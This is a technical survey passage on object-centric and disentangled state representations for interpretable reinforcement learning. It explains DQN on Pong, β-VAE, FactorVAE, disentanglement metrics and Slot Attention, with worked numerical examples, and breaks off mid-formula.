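# Object-centric and disentangled state representations as a basis for interpretable reinforcement learning

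## What a learned agent sees, and what would make its policy interpretable

In reinforcement learning, a program called the agent learns by trial and error how to act. An agent that works from images must summarize each image before it can choose an action, and in most systems the summary is a long list of numbers that no person can read. Object-centric state representations aim to describe the scene with a separate entry for each object, and disentangled ones with a separate entry for each property, such as colour or position. Researchers hope this will let people read the rule the agent follows, check it before relying on the agent, and correct it where it is wrong.

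### From screen to action

At each time step, the agent receives an observation from its environment, chooses an action and gets back a number called the reward. A common test case is the Atari 2600 version of Pong. According to *Pong*, a documentation page from Farama, the foundation that maintains the test software, the agent controls the right-hand paddle and the computer controls the left. The agent gains a point when the ball gets past the opponent and loses one when the ball gets past its own paddle. The observation is the screen, 210 pixels high and 160 wide, with three colour values per pixel. Each of the six available actions moves the paddle up, moves it down or leaves it alone.

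A policy is the rule that maps the agent's summary of the situation to an action, or to probabilities over actions. A good policy collects reward over the long run, so the quantity to maximise is the return,

$$G_t = \sum_{k=0}^{\infty} \gamma^k r_{t+k},$$

where $r_{t+k}$ is the reward $k$ steps later and the discount factor $\gamma$, at least 0 and below 1, makes early rewards count for more than late ones. The value of a situation is the return the agent can expect from there under a given policy. The action-value $Q(s,a)$ is the same expectation when the agent starts by taking action $a$ in situation $s$. In Pong a paddle movement may earn its point only many steps later, and the learning algorithm uses values to carry the credit back. Under the best possible policy,

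$$Q^*(s,a) = \mathbb{E}\left[r + \gamma \max_{a'} Q^*(s',a')\right],$$

where $s'$ is the next situation. An action is worth its immediate reward plus the discounted worth of the best action afterwards. One can therefore train a network by nudging its estimate of the left side towards its own estimate of the right side, over and over, on recorded play.

Mnih, Kavukcuoglu and colleagues (2013), in *Playing Atari with Deep Reinforcement Learning*, trained agents to play seven Atari games, including Pong. Their network, DQN, received the video, the reward, a signal that the game was over and the list of legal actions, but not the emulator's memory, where the game stores the ball's position. A single frame doesn't show which way the ball is moving, so the input was the last four frames, converted to grey and reduced to 84 × 84 pixels each, for a total of 28,224 numbers. Two layers of convolutional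 filters (small pattern detectors that slide over the image) and one further layer turn these into 256 numbers. A final linear layer uses the 256 numbers to compute an action-value for each action, and the agent takes the action with the highest value, except for occasional random moves.

Such a network divides naturally into an encoder, which turns the observation into a state representation (here the 256 numbers), and a policy, which maps that representation to an action. Echchahed and Castro (2025), in *A Survey of State Representation Learning for Deep Reinforcement Learning*, write the two steps as $x_t = \phi(o_t)$ and $a_t = \psi_\pi(x_t)$. In DQN, the reward trains both parts end to end. Other systems train the encoder on a separate objective. Echchahed and Castro see a case for this in complex environments, where end-to-end agents need more and more data and have trouble with minor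 changes. The division also matters for interpretability, because researchers can require the numbers passed from the encoder to the policy to mean something.

Agents can learn to play well from pixels. According to the textbook *Learning to Play* (2026), by 2020 one system had succeeded across 57 Atari games. But such a network is hard to interpret, because a person who inspects it finds 256 unlabeled numbers.

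### One frame, written two ways

As pixels, one Pong frame is 210 × 160 × 3 = 100,800 numbers between 0 and 255. Hardly any of that is information about the game. Anand, Racah and colleagues (2019), in *Unsupervised State Representation Learning in Atari*, went through the commented source code of 22 Atari games to find which bytes of memory hold the state of play. For Pong they ended up with six variables: the height of each paddle, the two coordinates of the ball and the two scores. A player can ignore the scores but needs the ball's velocity, which is the change in its position from one frame to the next. That makes six numbers again. A frame might look like this, with heights counted in pixels from the top of the screen:

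- own paddle: y = 60
- opponent's paddle: y = 50
- ball: x = 80, y = 42, moving 2 pixels right and 1 pixel down per step

This is a symbolic state, a list of objects with human-named properties. A complete policy for it fits on one line: if the ball is above the agent's paddle, move up; otherwise, move down.

Anyone who reads that line can also find its fault. The agent's paddle is at about x = 140, so the ball will reach it in 30 more steps, at y = 72 if we ignore bounces. That is below the paddle, but the rule moves the paddle up because the ball is above it now. The rule is also easy to fix. When the ball is approaching, the rule should compare the paddle's height with the height at which the ball will arrive, $y + \Delta y \cdot (140 - x)/\Delta x$.

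No such one-line rule exists for the pixels, because none of the 100,800 numbers in a frame represents the height of the ball. The value at row 42, column 80 is bright in this frame and dark a moment later. A programmer could write code that searches the screen for a small patch of the right colour, as *OCAtari* (Delfosse, Blüml and colleagues, 2023) does for 46 Atari games. But that code is an encoder, and the one-line rule applies to its output, not to the pixels.

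The object list involves choices too. Delfosse and colleagues define an object as any element that is small relative to the agent and that the agent can interact with, and they describe each object by category, position, size and colour. By this definition, Pong has three moving objects and two score displays, while the walls the ball bounces off are background. Leaving out the walls does little harm because an agent can learn the boundaries from experience. In Ms. Pac-Man, the same definition excludes the maze, and they warn that agents may struggle without it.

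### Interpretable models and explained ones

*A Survey on Interpretable Reinforcement Learning* (Glanois, Weng and colleagues, 2021) distinguishes interpretability from explainability, terms that much of the literature uses interchangeably. A model is interpretable if a person can follow the model itself. Explainability means applying a separate method to the model, usually after training, to produce an account of its decisions. A heat map of the pixels that most affected DQN's choice is an explanation, whereas the one-line Pong rule is interpretable without one. An account added afterwards can also miss what matters, and *Interpretable Concept Bottlenecks to Align Reinforcement Learning Agents* (2024) documents Pong agents that relied on the height of the opponent's paddle.

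Glanois and colleagues borrow some more precise terms. A model is simulatable if a person can work through it by hand, which depends largely on its size. A small decision tree is simulatable, a very deep one is not, and a neural network with a few units might be. A model is decomposable if each of its parts, including its inputs, makes sense on its own. DQN's last layer shows why the definition includes inputs. The layer is linear, about as simple as a model gets, but nobody can interpret a weight of 0.3 on unit 117 without knowing what unit 117 represents.

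The survey by Glanois and colleagues sorts the field by which component a person can inspect: the inputs to the decision, the model of the environment (how states change and what earns reward), or the decision rule itself. State representations belong with the inputs. The other two components depend on them, since a person can read a rule or a prediction only if its terms mean something to them. But readable inputs do not guarantee a readable policy. Delfosse and colleagues trained Atari agents on clean object positions, using a network with two layers of 64 units as the policy. Although every input had a name, the policy still consisted of thousands of weights. Glanois and colleagues also point out that an engineer, an end user and a legislator may each find different things intelligible, and they mostly adopt the engineer's point of view.

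### Autoencoders, latents and factors of variation

The six Pong numbers came from people who had studied the game's code. A street camera or a robot's workbench has no such code, so it would help if a network could find comparable numbers from images alone. The usual starting point is the autoencoder. *Reducing the dimensionality of data with neural networks* (Hinton and Salakhutdinov, 2006) describes it as a network with a small central layer that learns to reconstruct its own input. An encoder $f$ compresses the image $x$ into a short list of numbers $h = f(x)$, called latents, and a decoder $g$ reconstructs the image from $h$. Training adjusts both until $g(f(x))$ is close to $x$, and it requires no labels. Because the central layer is too small to copy the image, the network has to exploit regularities in the images, and Pong frames differ in little besides the paddles, the ball and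 the scores.

A factor of variation is a property that can change independently of the others, such as the height of one paddle. *Representation Learning* (Bengio, Courville and Vincent, 2012) made it an aim of the field to disentangle as many factors as possible while discarding as little information as is practical, since nobody knows in advance which factors a later task will need. In a disentangled representation, each latent carries information about at most one factor. An object-centric representation instead divides the information among a set of vectors, called slots, each meant to describe one object.

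A plain autoencoder delivers neither, and *Independently Controllable Factors* (2017) gives the reason in a line of algebra. Take any invertible transformation $T$, replace the encoder $f$ by $T \circ f$ and the decoder $g$ by $g \circ T^{-1}$, and the reconstruction error stays exactly the same. Suppose a network has found the paddle height $p$ and the ball height $b$. Another network could just as well hold

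$$h_1 = 0.6p + 0.8b, \qquad h_2 = 0.8p - 0.6b,$$

from which its decoder recovers $p = 0.6h_1 + 0.8h_2$ and $b = 0.8h_1 - 0.6h_2$. In the frame above, with $p = 60$ and $b = 42$, the latents are 69.6 and 22.8. The reconstructed pictures are identical, but a person who looks at 69.6 learns neither height.

This mixing need not hurt a neural policy's performance, because the policy's first layer can undo it. A representation can therefore contain a variable without giving it a latent of its own. Anand and colleagues test whether the information is present. They freeze an encoder and train a probe, a small linear classifier with access to the labels, to predict each game variable from the representation. Because a linear map can also unmix $h_1$ and $h_2$, the probe can score well even when no person could name what each latent represents.

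### Earlier attempts to give agents readable states

Agents with readable states predate deep reinforcement learning. *Relational Reinforcement Learning* (Džeroski, De Raedt and Driessens, 2001) described states and actions in a logical language, with facts such as "block a is on block b", so that experience with some blocks could carry over to others.

Diuk, Cohen and Littman (2008), in *An Object-Oriented Representation for Efficient Reinforcement Learning*, built a simpler formalism, the object-oriented Markov decision process. A Markov decision process is the standard mathematical model of how an agent interacts with its environment, and consists of states, actions, probabilities of moving between states, and rewards. In the object-oriented version, each object belongs to a class and has attributes, and the state is the list of all attribute values. An action's effect depends on relations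 between objects, such as touching, regardless of where the objects are on the map. Their first test was Taxi, a grid world in which a cab fetches a passenger and drives to a destination. Once an agent with this representation learns that driving north into a wall has no effect, it can apply this to every wall. On a 5 × 5 grid with 500 states, it needed 529 steps to learn an optimal policy for a set of test positions, against 1,676 for a comparable algorithm whose state was a set of variables without objects. On a 10 × 10 grid with 7,200 states, the figures were 821 and 19,866.

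Diuk and colleagues chose that system's classes and relations by hand. For their later test on the first screen of the video game Pitfall, they used a simple heuristic that identified objects as clusters of colour. Their algorithm also assumed a deterministic environment. They left learning the classes automatically to future work.

In *Towards Deep Symbolic Reinforcement Learning*, Garnelo, Arulkumaran and Shanahan (2016) used a neural "back end" to turn pixels into symbols and a symbolic "front end" to learn which action to take. Their prototype played a toy game in which a plus sign should collect crosses and avoid circles. They trained a convolutional autoencoder on 5,000 random screens. The system treated the points where the autoencoder's middle layer responded most strongly as objects, sorted them into types by the similarity of the response, and tracked them from frame to frame. For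 each pair of object types, the agent learned a separate table of action-values based on relative position. It then took the action with the highest total value across the tables. One can see why the agent moved up by finding the table that favoured that action.

When the objects lay in new random places each game, about 70% of those the symbolic agent collected were crosses, while DQN remained around 50%, the chance level, for 1,000 rounds of training. On a fixed grid, DQN soon learned to run down a diagonal and reached 100%, while the symbolic agent stayed at 70%. The experiment was small, with three shapes on a plain background and several hand-set thresholds and weights. Garnelo and colleagues wrote that more realistic images would need a deeper network able to learn disentangled representations without supervision.

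Researchers have been slow to build agents that combine learned object perception with an interpretable policy. *Interpretable end-to-end Neurosymbolic Reinforcement Learning agents* (2024) introduces Atari agents that combine a rule-based policy with components trained without labels, and presents them as the first end-to-end agents of their type. *Reframing Object-Centric Reinforcement Learning* (Derstroff, Blüml et al., 2026) still assumes that an upstream detector supplies the objects, and its Atari experiments read them from the game's memory.

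### Three views and four questions

Researchers disagree about where the objects and properties should come from. Some want a network to learn them without labels, under constraints that favour separate factors or slots, so that nobody has to anticipate what a scene will contain. Others want people to specify them, because they think a state meant for human readers should consist of named objects and relations from the start. More recently, some have proposed keeping the dense features of large vision networks already trained on ordinary images, which form a grid of patch vectors, and reading objects out of that grid when a task calls for them. These researchers differ on whether unlabelled images can determine the true factors and objects, whether the units a network learns match the ones people would name, whether an agent acts better with such a state than without it, and whether people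 can read and correct the resulting policy.

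## The case for learning separate factors of variation without labels

Researchers who want a network to find the units by itself start from the claim that, although an image contains thousands of numbers, only a few things vary from one image to the next, and many of them vary independently. *β-VAE* (Higgins, Matthey et al., 2017) gives the example of a program that draws an apple from a shape, a colour and a size. Because the program picks each property separately, if it can draw a small green apple, it can also draw a small red one or a big green one. If a representation keeps these properties in separate latents, a classifier that relies on shape keeps working when the colours change. *DARLA* (Higgins, Pal et al., 2017) applies the same argument to an agent that should pick up oranges but has only seen them in blue rooms. If fruit and room colour are in separate latents, the agent's policy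 can ignore the room's colour.

Bengio, Courville and Vincent also wanted representations to be reusable. Separate factors appeal to a person reading a policy because each latent would have one meaning.

*Disentangling by Factorising* (Kim and Mnih, 2018) gives three reasons for learning factors without labels: people learn them that way, labels are expensive, and labellers may be inconsistent or leave out factors that are hard for people to identify. Learning without labels could recover those omitted factors, but people will also struggle to interpret a policy that relies on them.

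Kim and Mnih trace the idea of learning separate factors without labels to a 1992 method by Jürgen Schmidhuber that penalised an autoencoder whenever one latent was predictable from the others. Such early methods did not scale well to complex images. The methods that introduced the field's current terms date from 2013 to 2018, and nearly all modify the variational autoencoder.

### The variational autoencoder's objective

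Nothing in a plain autoencoder's training objective favours a latent that encodes only the paddle's height over one that mixes paddle and ball. The variational autoencoder, or VAE, adds a penalty on the information in each latent. In *Auto-Encoding Variational Bayes*, Kingma and Welling (2013) assume that every image $x$ is generated in two steps. First, latents $z$ are drawn from a fixed prior distribution $p(z)$. Then an image is drawn from $p(x|z)$, which the decoder learns to approximate. A good model makes the images in the dataset probable, so training should maximise $\log p(x)$. Computing this directly would require summing over every possible $z$, which is intractable.

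The encoder gets around this. For each image it outputs a distribution $q(z|x)$, the posterior, over the latents that could have produced the image. Since $p(x) = p(x,z)/p(z|x)$ for any $z$, one can average over the encoder's guesses and write

$$\log p(x) = \mathbb{E}_{q}\left[\log \frac{p(x,z)}{q(z|x)}\right] + \mathbb{E}_{q}\left[\log \frac{q(z|x)}{p(z|x)}\right].$$

The second term is a Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, a measure of how far one distribution is from another, and it is never negative. The first term is therefore a lower bound on $\log p(x)$, and training can maximise the bound instead. Replacing $p(x,z)$ by $p(x|z)\,p(z)$ gives

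$$\mathcal{L} = \mathbb{E}_{q}\left[\log p(x|z)\right] - D_{KL}\left(q(z|x)\,\|\,p(z)\right).$$

The first part rewards accurate reconstruction. The second charges the encoder for moving away from the prior.

In the usual version, the prior for each latent is a normal distribution with mean 0 and standard deviation 1. The encoder outputs a mean $\mu$ and a standard deviation $\sigma$ for each latent, and the decoder receives $\mu$ plus random noise of size $\sigma$. The encoder also treats the latents as independent given the image, so the noise in one is unrelated to the noise in another. The charge for a single latent is then

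$$\tfrac{1}{2}\left(\mu^2 + \sigma^2 - 1 - \ln \sigma^2\right).$$

Suppose a latent encodes the position of a ball near the edge of the screen, with $\mu = 2$ and a precise $\sigma = 0.1$. Its KL penalty is ½(4 + 0.01 − 1 + 4.61), or about 3.8 nats (a nat is about 1.44 bits). With a less precise $\sigma = 0.5$, the penalty is 2.3 nats. A latent that ignores the image has $\mu = 0$ and $\sigma = 1$, so its penalty is zero.

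### What β changes

Higgins, Matthey and colleagues asked for the best reconstruction subject to a limit on the KL term. Turning the limit into a penalty, by the standard method of Lagrange multipliers, puts a weight in front of the charge:

$$\mathcal{L}_\beta = \mathbb{E}_{q}\left[\log p(x|z)\right] - \beta\, D_{KL}\left(q(z|x)\,\|\,p(z)\right).$$

With β = 1, this is the ordinary VAE. With β = 4, encoding the ball precisely adds 15.2 to the loss instead of 3.8, so training favors a precise encoding only if it lowers the reconstruction loss by more than 15.2.

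Higgins and colleagues' main test used 737,280 small drawings of a heart, an oval or a square, in every combination of 32 horizontal positions, 32 vertical positions, 6 sizes and 40 rotations. With ten latents and β = 4, the network encoded horizontal position, vertical position and size in one latent each, and rotation in two. With β = 1, all but one of the latents mixed at least two factors. Even with β = 4, a person needs to know the shape before reading the angle, because the rotation latents repeated once per turn for the heart, twice for the oval and four times for the square. The researchers report no separate latent for shape.

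Higgins et al. scored the models by holding one factor fixed across pairs of images and training a linear classifier to identify that factor from the average differences between the latents. The classifier was right 99.2% of the time for β-VAE and 61.6% for the VAE. Kim and Mnih found that a model that ignored orientation altogether could still score 100%, because the classifier identified orientation by elimination.

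There is no formula for the best β. If β is too low, the factors stay mixed, and if it is too high, the model has fewer channels than factors and mixes them again. Higgins and colleagues choose β either with some labelled data or by varying one latent at a time and looking at the decoded pictures. Training needs no labels, but a person's idea of the right factors can still influence which model is chosen.

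### Why latents tend to line up with factors

The VAE's bound does not by itself favour separate factors. Rolínek, Zietlow and Martius (2018), in *Variational Autoencoders Pursue PCA Directions (by Accident)*, show that rotating the latents and adjusting the decoder to match leaves the bound unchanged if the encoder can use Gaussian noise with any covariance. Latents that mix the paddle and ball heights would then score as well as latents that keep them separate.

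A β-VAE favors separating the factors because each latent has its own independent noise, a restriction researchers probably adopted for convenience. Noise in a latent causes errors in the reconstructed image, but reducing it increases the KL penalty. The network should therefore encode most precisely whatever affects the image most. Because it sets one level of precision per latent, it can treat a more important factor differently from a less important one only if they are in different latents. *Understanding disentangling in β-VAE* (Burgess, Higgins and colleagues, 2018) proposed this explanation, and Rolínek and colleagues proved a version of it.

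They illustrate it with a decoder that turns two latents into three pixels, $4x + y$, $-3x + y$ and $5x - y$. Noise in the latents causes an average squared error of

$$50\sigma_x^2 + 3\sigma_y^2,$$

because 50 and 3 are the sums of the squared coefficients. Fix the total precision by fixing the product $\sigma_x\sigma_y = s$. The best division between the two latents gives an error of $2\sqrt{50 \cdot 3}\,s$, or about $24.5s$. Now rotate the latents by 45 degrees and adjust the decoder to match. The weights become 30.5 and 22.5, and the smallest possible error rises to $52.4s$. Without noise the two networks would draw identical pictures, but the rotated one pays more than twice as much for its noise.

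This mechanism depends on the factors having unequal effects on the picture. The two paddles in Pong are the same size, and moving either by a pixel changes the picture by the same amount. The two weights are therefore equal before and after any rotation, so the mechanism gives no reason to expect latents that encode the two heights separately rather than as a mixture. It also doesn't explain why β-VAE's position latents followed the horizontal and vertical axes, an outcome that Higgins and colleagues call very common but not guaranteed.

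Rolínek and colleagues tested the explanation by letting the noise take any Gaussian shape. On the drawings of hearts, ovals and squares, β-VAE's average disentanglement score, on a scale from 0 to 1, fell from 0.33 to 0.12, close to the plain autoencoder's 0.09. This drop supports the mechanism, but 0.33 is a low score and individual runs varied widely, so the mechanism at best produces a tendency toward disentanglement.

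A high β can also make the network lose detail. Burgess and colleagues gave a simplified model the true factors and gradually raised the number of nats it could pass on. Below 5 nats it passed on only position. Size followed at about 6 nats, and the reconstructions showed the right shape at 15.4 nats and the right rotation at 23.8. The order depends on how much each factor changes the pixels, so a high β can remove the factors that change them least. In Pong, such a network may drop the ball, which covers only a few pixels but decides every point. The DARLA researchers lost important details this way on some tasks, and switched from reconstructing pixels to reconstructing another network's features. Burgess and colleagues proposed replacing the fixed penalty on the KL term with a penalty on its distance from a target that rises during training, so that the network can add detail after it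 has separated the main factors.

### Penalising dependence alone

The KL charge does two jobs, and only one of them encourages separation. Chen, Li and colleagues (2018), in *Isolating Sources of Disentanglement in VAEs*, split its average over the dataset into three parts:

$$I(x;z) \;+\; D_{KL}\Big(q(z)\,\Big\|\,\prod_j q(z_j)\Big) \;+\; \sum_j D_{KL}\big(q(z_j)\,\|\,p(z_j)\big).$$

Here $q(z)$ is the distribution of latents over the whole dataset. The first part is the information the latents carry about the image, and penalising it blurs the reconstruction. The second, called the total correlation, is zero only when the latents are statistically independent. The third keeps each latent's distribution close to its prior. β-VAE multiplies all three by β. FactorVAE (Kim and Mnih) and β-TCVAE (Chen and colleagues) put extra weight only on the total correlation.

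The total correlation is hard to compute because it involves the whole dataset. To estimate it, FactorVAE takes a batch of latent vectors and permutes each latent separately across the batch, which destroys any dependence between latents but leaves each one's distribution intact. A second network then learns to tell real vectors from shuffled ones, which it can do better when the latents are more dependent. β-TCVAE estimates the same quantity from a weighted batch without a second network. Both methods reached higher disentanglement than β-VAE for a given quality of reconstruction or model fit.

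Statistically independent latents can still mix the true factors. For Gaussian latents, *Revisiting Factorizing Aggregated Posterior in Learning Disentangled Representations* (2020) gives the total correlation as half the log of the ratio between the product of the variances and the covariance determinant. Suppose paddle height $p$ and ball height $b$ vary independently, with variances 4 and 1. The mixtures $0.6p + 0.8b$ and $0.8p - 0.6b$ have variances 2.08 and 2.92 and determinant 4, so their total correlation is ½ ln(6.07/4), about 0.21 nats, and training with the penalty favors unmixing them. If both heights have variance 1, the mixtures have zero total correlation and the penalty has no effect on them. A network can always rescale the heights to equal variance before mixing them. This is a simple case of the impossibility theorem in *A Sober Look at the Unsupervised Learning of Disentangled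 Representations* (2020), which states that no method can find the true factors from unlabelled data without further assumptions.

### Two definitions of disentanglement

Kim and Mnih define a disentangled representation as one in which each latent variable represents one factor of variation, a definition they credit to Bengio and colleagues. They call it simplistic because it allows neither correlated factors nor hierarchies of factors. It also assumes that the list of factors is given.

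Higgins, Amos and colleagues (2018), in *Towards a Definition of Disentangled Representations*, start instead from the ways in which a scene can change. Their example is a grid world with one object that can move sideways, move up or down, or change colour around a circle of hues. An object that leaves the grid on one side comes back on the other. Each kind of change leaves the other properties alone, and together the changes form what mathematicians call a symmetry group, $G = G_1 \times G_2 \times G_3$. Let $f$ map a state $w$ of the world to its representation. The representation is disentangled if

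$$f(g \cdot w) = g \cdot f(w) \quad \text{for every change } g,$$

and if it divides into subspaces such that each $G_i$ affects only its own. Moving the object and then encoding the picture must give the same result as encoding the picture and then changing the "sideways" part of the representation.

The symmetry definition settles some old arguments, such as whether a representation should have a separate latent for each axis of rotation in three dimensions. It should not, because turning an object 90 degrees about one axis and then another gives a different result from making the same turns in the opposite order. Rotations in three dimensions therefore do not split into three independent kinds of change, and a representation has to keep them together in one block of several numbers.

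The definition allows any choice of axes, so a disentangled representation may not be interpretable. In the mixed-heights example, moving the paddle always shifts the pair $(h_1, h_2)$ along (0.6, 0.8), and moving the ball always shifts it along (0.8, −0.6). The pair counts as disentangled because the two movements never interfere, but neither number means anything to a reader who doesn't know the directions. The definition also applies only relative to a given division of the changes into groups. Higgins, Amos and colleagues leave finding a natural division to future work, and expect agents to discover it by acting. *Symmetry-Based Disentangled Representation Learning requires Interaction with Environments* (2019) takes the same position in its title.

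### Scoring a representation

The common scores measure the first definition. To compute them, researchers need images whose true factors they know, which usually means synthetic ones. Eastwood and Williams (2018), in *A Framework for the Quantitative Evaluation of Disentangled Representations*, train a model to predict each factor from the latents and record how much it relies on each latent. Their framework goes by the name DCI, for disentanglement, completeness and informativeness. With three latents and two factors, the importance matrix might look like this:

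| Latent | Paddle height | Ball height |
|---|---|---|
| $z_1$ | 0.8 | 0 |
| $z_2$ | 0.2 | 0.2 |
| $z_3$ | 0 | 0.8 |

The disentanglement score of each row is 1 minus the entropy of its proportions (its entries divided by their sum), with logarithms to the base of the number of factors. The first and third latents score 1 because each is important for only one factor, and $z_2$ scores 0 because it is equally important for both. Weighting each latent by its share of the total importance (0.4, 0.2 and 0.4) gives an overall score of 0.8. Completeness is the same calculation for the columns, with the number of latents as the base. Each height scores about 0.54 because it is spread over two latents, with proportions 0.8, 0.2 and 0. Prediction error measures informativeness. The mixed heights show why several scores are necessary. They are perfectly informative, but their disentanglement under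 a linear model is only about 0.015 if the two heights vary equally.

Chen and colleagues proposed the mutual information gap, or MIG, which needs no trained predictor. For each factor $v_k$, it compares the two latents that carry the most information about it:

$$\text{MIG} = \frac{1}{K}\sum_{k=1}^{K} \frac{I(z_{\text{best}}; v_k) - I(z_{\text{second}}; v_k)}{H(v_k)},$$

where $H(v_k)$ is the entropy of the factor. If the paddle has 32 equally likely heights, the entropy is ln 32, or 3.47 nats. If the best latent carries 2.8 nats about the height and the next best 0.7, the gap for this factor is 0.61.

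The scores penalise different faults. Two latents that hold the sine and cosine of an angle get a low MIG and a low completeness, even if each depends only on the angle. MIG is computed separately for each factor, so a latent that carries two factors can score well as long as no other latent carries them. DCI's disentanglement score does penalise this second fault, which is worse for someone checking a policy because the policy can respond to a property that the latent's name doesn't mention.

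Eastwood and Williams applied their scores to pictures of a teapot with varying colour and orientation. With a linear predictor, the VAE scored 0.67 for disentanglement and β-VAE scored 0.66. With a random forest, a more flexible predictor, they scored 0.86 and 0.90. The choice of predictor affected the scores more than β did, and β-VAE did not show the large advantage it had in the original experiment.

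### Factors in the world models of 2025 and 2026

New VAE variants still appear. *Disentanglement with Factor Quantized Variational Autoencoders* (2024) combines the total-correlation penalty with discrete latents, and *A Unified Latent Space Disentanglement VAE Framework with Robust Disentanglement Effectiveness Evaluation* (2026) treats the VAE, β-VAE and FactorVAE as special cases of one objective. In reinforcement learning, much of the recent work on factors concerns world models, which predict how a representation changes after an action so that an agent can plan ahead. *From Pixels to Factors* (2025) stays close to the original aim, with state variables the agent can control independently. Other methods use actions, rewards or labels to divide the state into a few large parts.

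*DWM* (2026) writes each predicted change as a sum,

$$\Delta z = \Delta z^{\text{world}} + \Delta z^{\text{action}},$$

and trains an extra output for the part that would have happened anyway. After training it discards this output, which saves computation but leaves a person no separate parts to inspect while the agent runs. Jha, Lukas and colleagues (2026), in *CausalDreamer*, sort the state into four groups, according to whether the agent controls them and whether they matter for reward.

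*Disentangling Visual Dynamics for World Model Planning* (Shi, Guo and colleagues, 2026) separates the agent's motion from that of other objects. The method combines four paths for the agent with four for the other objects in the same scene, and trains the agent's part of the representation to stay the same when only the other objects move. In one encoder for MiniGrid, a set of grid-world navigation tasks, other objects' motion affected the representation 38% as much as the agent's own motion did. A learned projection reduced this to 2%. Using the separated parts in planning raised the success rate from 78.8% to 82.4%. However, training requires position and motion labels and a simulator that can replay one scene with different movements, so the method does not learn factors from images alone. A person can also tell which block of the representation concerns other objects, but the individual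 numbers in that block are unlabelled.

### What the policy receives

A policy built on a β-VAE typically receives a short vector of fixed length, such as the ten means $\mu_1$ to $\mu_{10}$, always in the same order. If the factors have separated well, a small decision tree can test $\mu_3$, and a person can find out what $\mu_3$ represents by moving it from −3 to 3 and watching which part of the decoded picture changes. This also shows how the latent's units correspond to pixels, which is necessary because a latent that encodes a paddle's height, for example, does so on its own scale.

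Assigning fixed latents to each object fails when a scene holds several similar objects. In a game with two identical balls, the first two latents might give the position of one ball and the next two the position of the other. If the balls circle each other for half a turn, each ends up where the other began. The picture is then the same as at the start, so the encoder must output the same four numbers. But if the first two latents had followed one ball smoothly, they would now give a different position. The latents must therefore jump at some point during the turn, and a rule about "the first ball" then applies to the other one.

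A third ball would need two more latents, which a fixed-length vector may not have. What the policy learns about the first ball also does not carry over to the second, because the second ball's position enters through different inputs with separate weights. These problems did not arise in the early experiments with hearts, teapots, chairs and faces, because each picture showed a single object.

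## The case for learning separate objects without labels

A fixed list of latents fails when a scene contains several similar objects. Researchers who favour object-centric representations therefore want the network to divide the scene into objects before describing each one, and to learn this division from unlabelled images.

### The binding problem

A representation could use four numbers to record whether anything red, anything green, any apple and any pear is in view. A red apple gives (1, 0, 1, 0) and a green pear gives (0, 1, 0, 1), so a picture of both gives (1, 1, 1, 1). A green apple next to a red pear also gives (1, 1, 1, 1), so an agent rewarded for picking red apples can't tell from these numbers whether one is in view.

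*On the Binding Problem in Artificial Neural Networks* (Greff, van Steenkiste and Schmidhuber, 2020) uses the apple and the pear to illustrate what neuroscientists call the superposition catastrophe. Frank Rosenblatt described a simple form of it in neural networks in 1961. Giving each object its own numbers for colour and shape could avoid this, but if the network learns different features for each object, the objects are hard to compare because they no longer share a format.

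Greff and colleagues trace the difficulty to how information flows through an ordinary network. The architecture and weights largely fix which numbers combine with which, and both stay the same after training, but the right combination of colour and shape changes with every picture. They call this inability to combine information flexibly the binding problem, and divide it into three functions. Segregation forms objects out of raw input, for example by deciding which pixels of a Pong frame belong to the ball. Representation keeps the ball's properties apart from the paddle's while describing both in the same format. Composition uses the separate descriptions together, for example in a rule that compares the ball's height with the paddle's.

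Greff and colleagues argue against relying on labels for segregation, the process of separating raw input into objects. What counts as an object depends on the context and the task, and even a tree, a hole or a river is hard to define formally. Greff and colleagues also think objects vary too much for any set of labelled examples to cover them.

The simplest remedy in their survey is to give each object a slot and process all slots with the same weights, so that they share a format. But identical slots that receive the same image all end up describing the same thing, so a slot-based model needs a way to make its slots differ.

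### Models before 2020

*QASA* (2026) sorts the early models into two families. Spatial-attention models, such as SPACE, tie each slot to a location in the image and record whether an object is there and the bounding box around it. The different locations distinguish the slots, but an object that moves far enough changes slots, and the method suits objects that are well separated and about the size the boxes allow. Scene-mixture models, such as MONet and IODINE, treat the image as a blend of several pictures, one per slot, with a mask that determines where each picture shows. MONet picks out one region after another. IODINE starts with a guess for every slot, then repeatedly decodes the guesses into an image, compares it with the real one and revises the slots. This handles irregular shapes but takes a lot of computation.

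### Slot Attention, step by step

*Object-Centric Learning with Slot Attention* (Locatello, Weissenborn and colleagues, 2020) kept the blended pictures but replaced IODINE's repeated decoding with a loop that needs less compute. A convolutional network first turns the image into a grid of vectors, one for each small patch, and adds the patch's position. Slot Attention then draws $K$ slots at random from a single normal distribution, whose mean and spread it learns in training. The random draw makes the slots differ, and because they share one distribution, a user can change their number after training.

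The loop compares every slot with every patch. Learned linear maps turn slot $i$ into a query $q_i$, and patch $j$ into a key $k_j$ and a value $v_j$. The score $M_{ij} = q_i \cdot k_j / \sqrt{D}$, where $D$ is the length of these vectors, measures how well the slot and the patch match. Three formulas turn the scores into an update $u_i$ for each slot:

$$a_{ij} = \frac{e^{M_{ij}}}{\sum_{l} e^{M_{lj}}}, \qquad w_{ij} = \frac{a_{ij}}{\sum_{n} a_{in}}, \qquad u_i = \sum_j w_{ij}\, v_j.$$

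The share $a_{ij}$ is the fraction of patch $j$ that goes to slot $i$. The shares of a patch sum to 1 across the slots, so a larger share for one slot leaves less for the others, which researchers call competition. Ordinary attention normalises over the patches instead, which would let two slots concentrate on the same patches while no slot covered the rest. Dividing a slot's shares by their total gives the weights $w_{ij}$, so the update is a weighted mean of patch values.

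Suppose that there are two slots and three patches, and that patches 1 and 2 show a red ball and patch 3 a blue block. By chance, slot A starts out closer to the ball:

| | Patch 1 | Patch 2 | Patch 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Scores of A and B | 2, 0 | 2, 0 | 0, 1 |
| Share of A | 0.88 | 0.88 | 0.27 |
| Share of B | 0.12 | 0.12 | 0.73 |
| Weight in A's mean | 0.43 | 0.43 | 0.13 |
| Weight in B's mean | 0.12 | 0.12 | 0.75 |

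The top left share is $e^2/(e^2 + e^0) = 0.88$, and the weight below it is 0.88 divided by A's total share of 2.03. If the ball patches have the value (1, 0) and the block patch has the value (0, 1), the update is (0.87, 0.13) for A and (0.25, 0.75) for B. A gated recurrent unit, a small network that blends an old state with new input, then moves each slot towards its update. Another small network refines the result. The loop repeats with the new slots, three times in training. Locatello and colleagues found that slots still mixed parts of several objects after one round and mostly held single objects after two.

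To train all this without labels, they decode the slots back into an image. The decoder copies a slot to every position of a grid, adds position information and outputs, for each pixel $p$, a colour $c_i(p)$ and a mask value. Another normalisation over slots turns the mask values into mixing proportions $m_i(p)$, and the reconstructed image is

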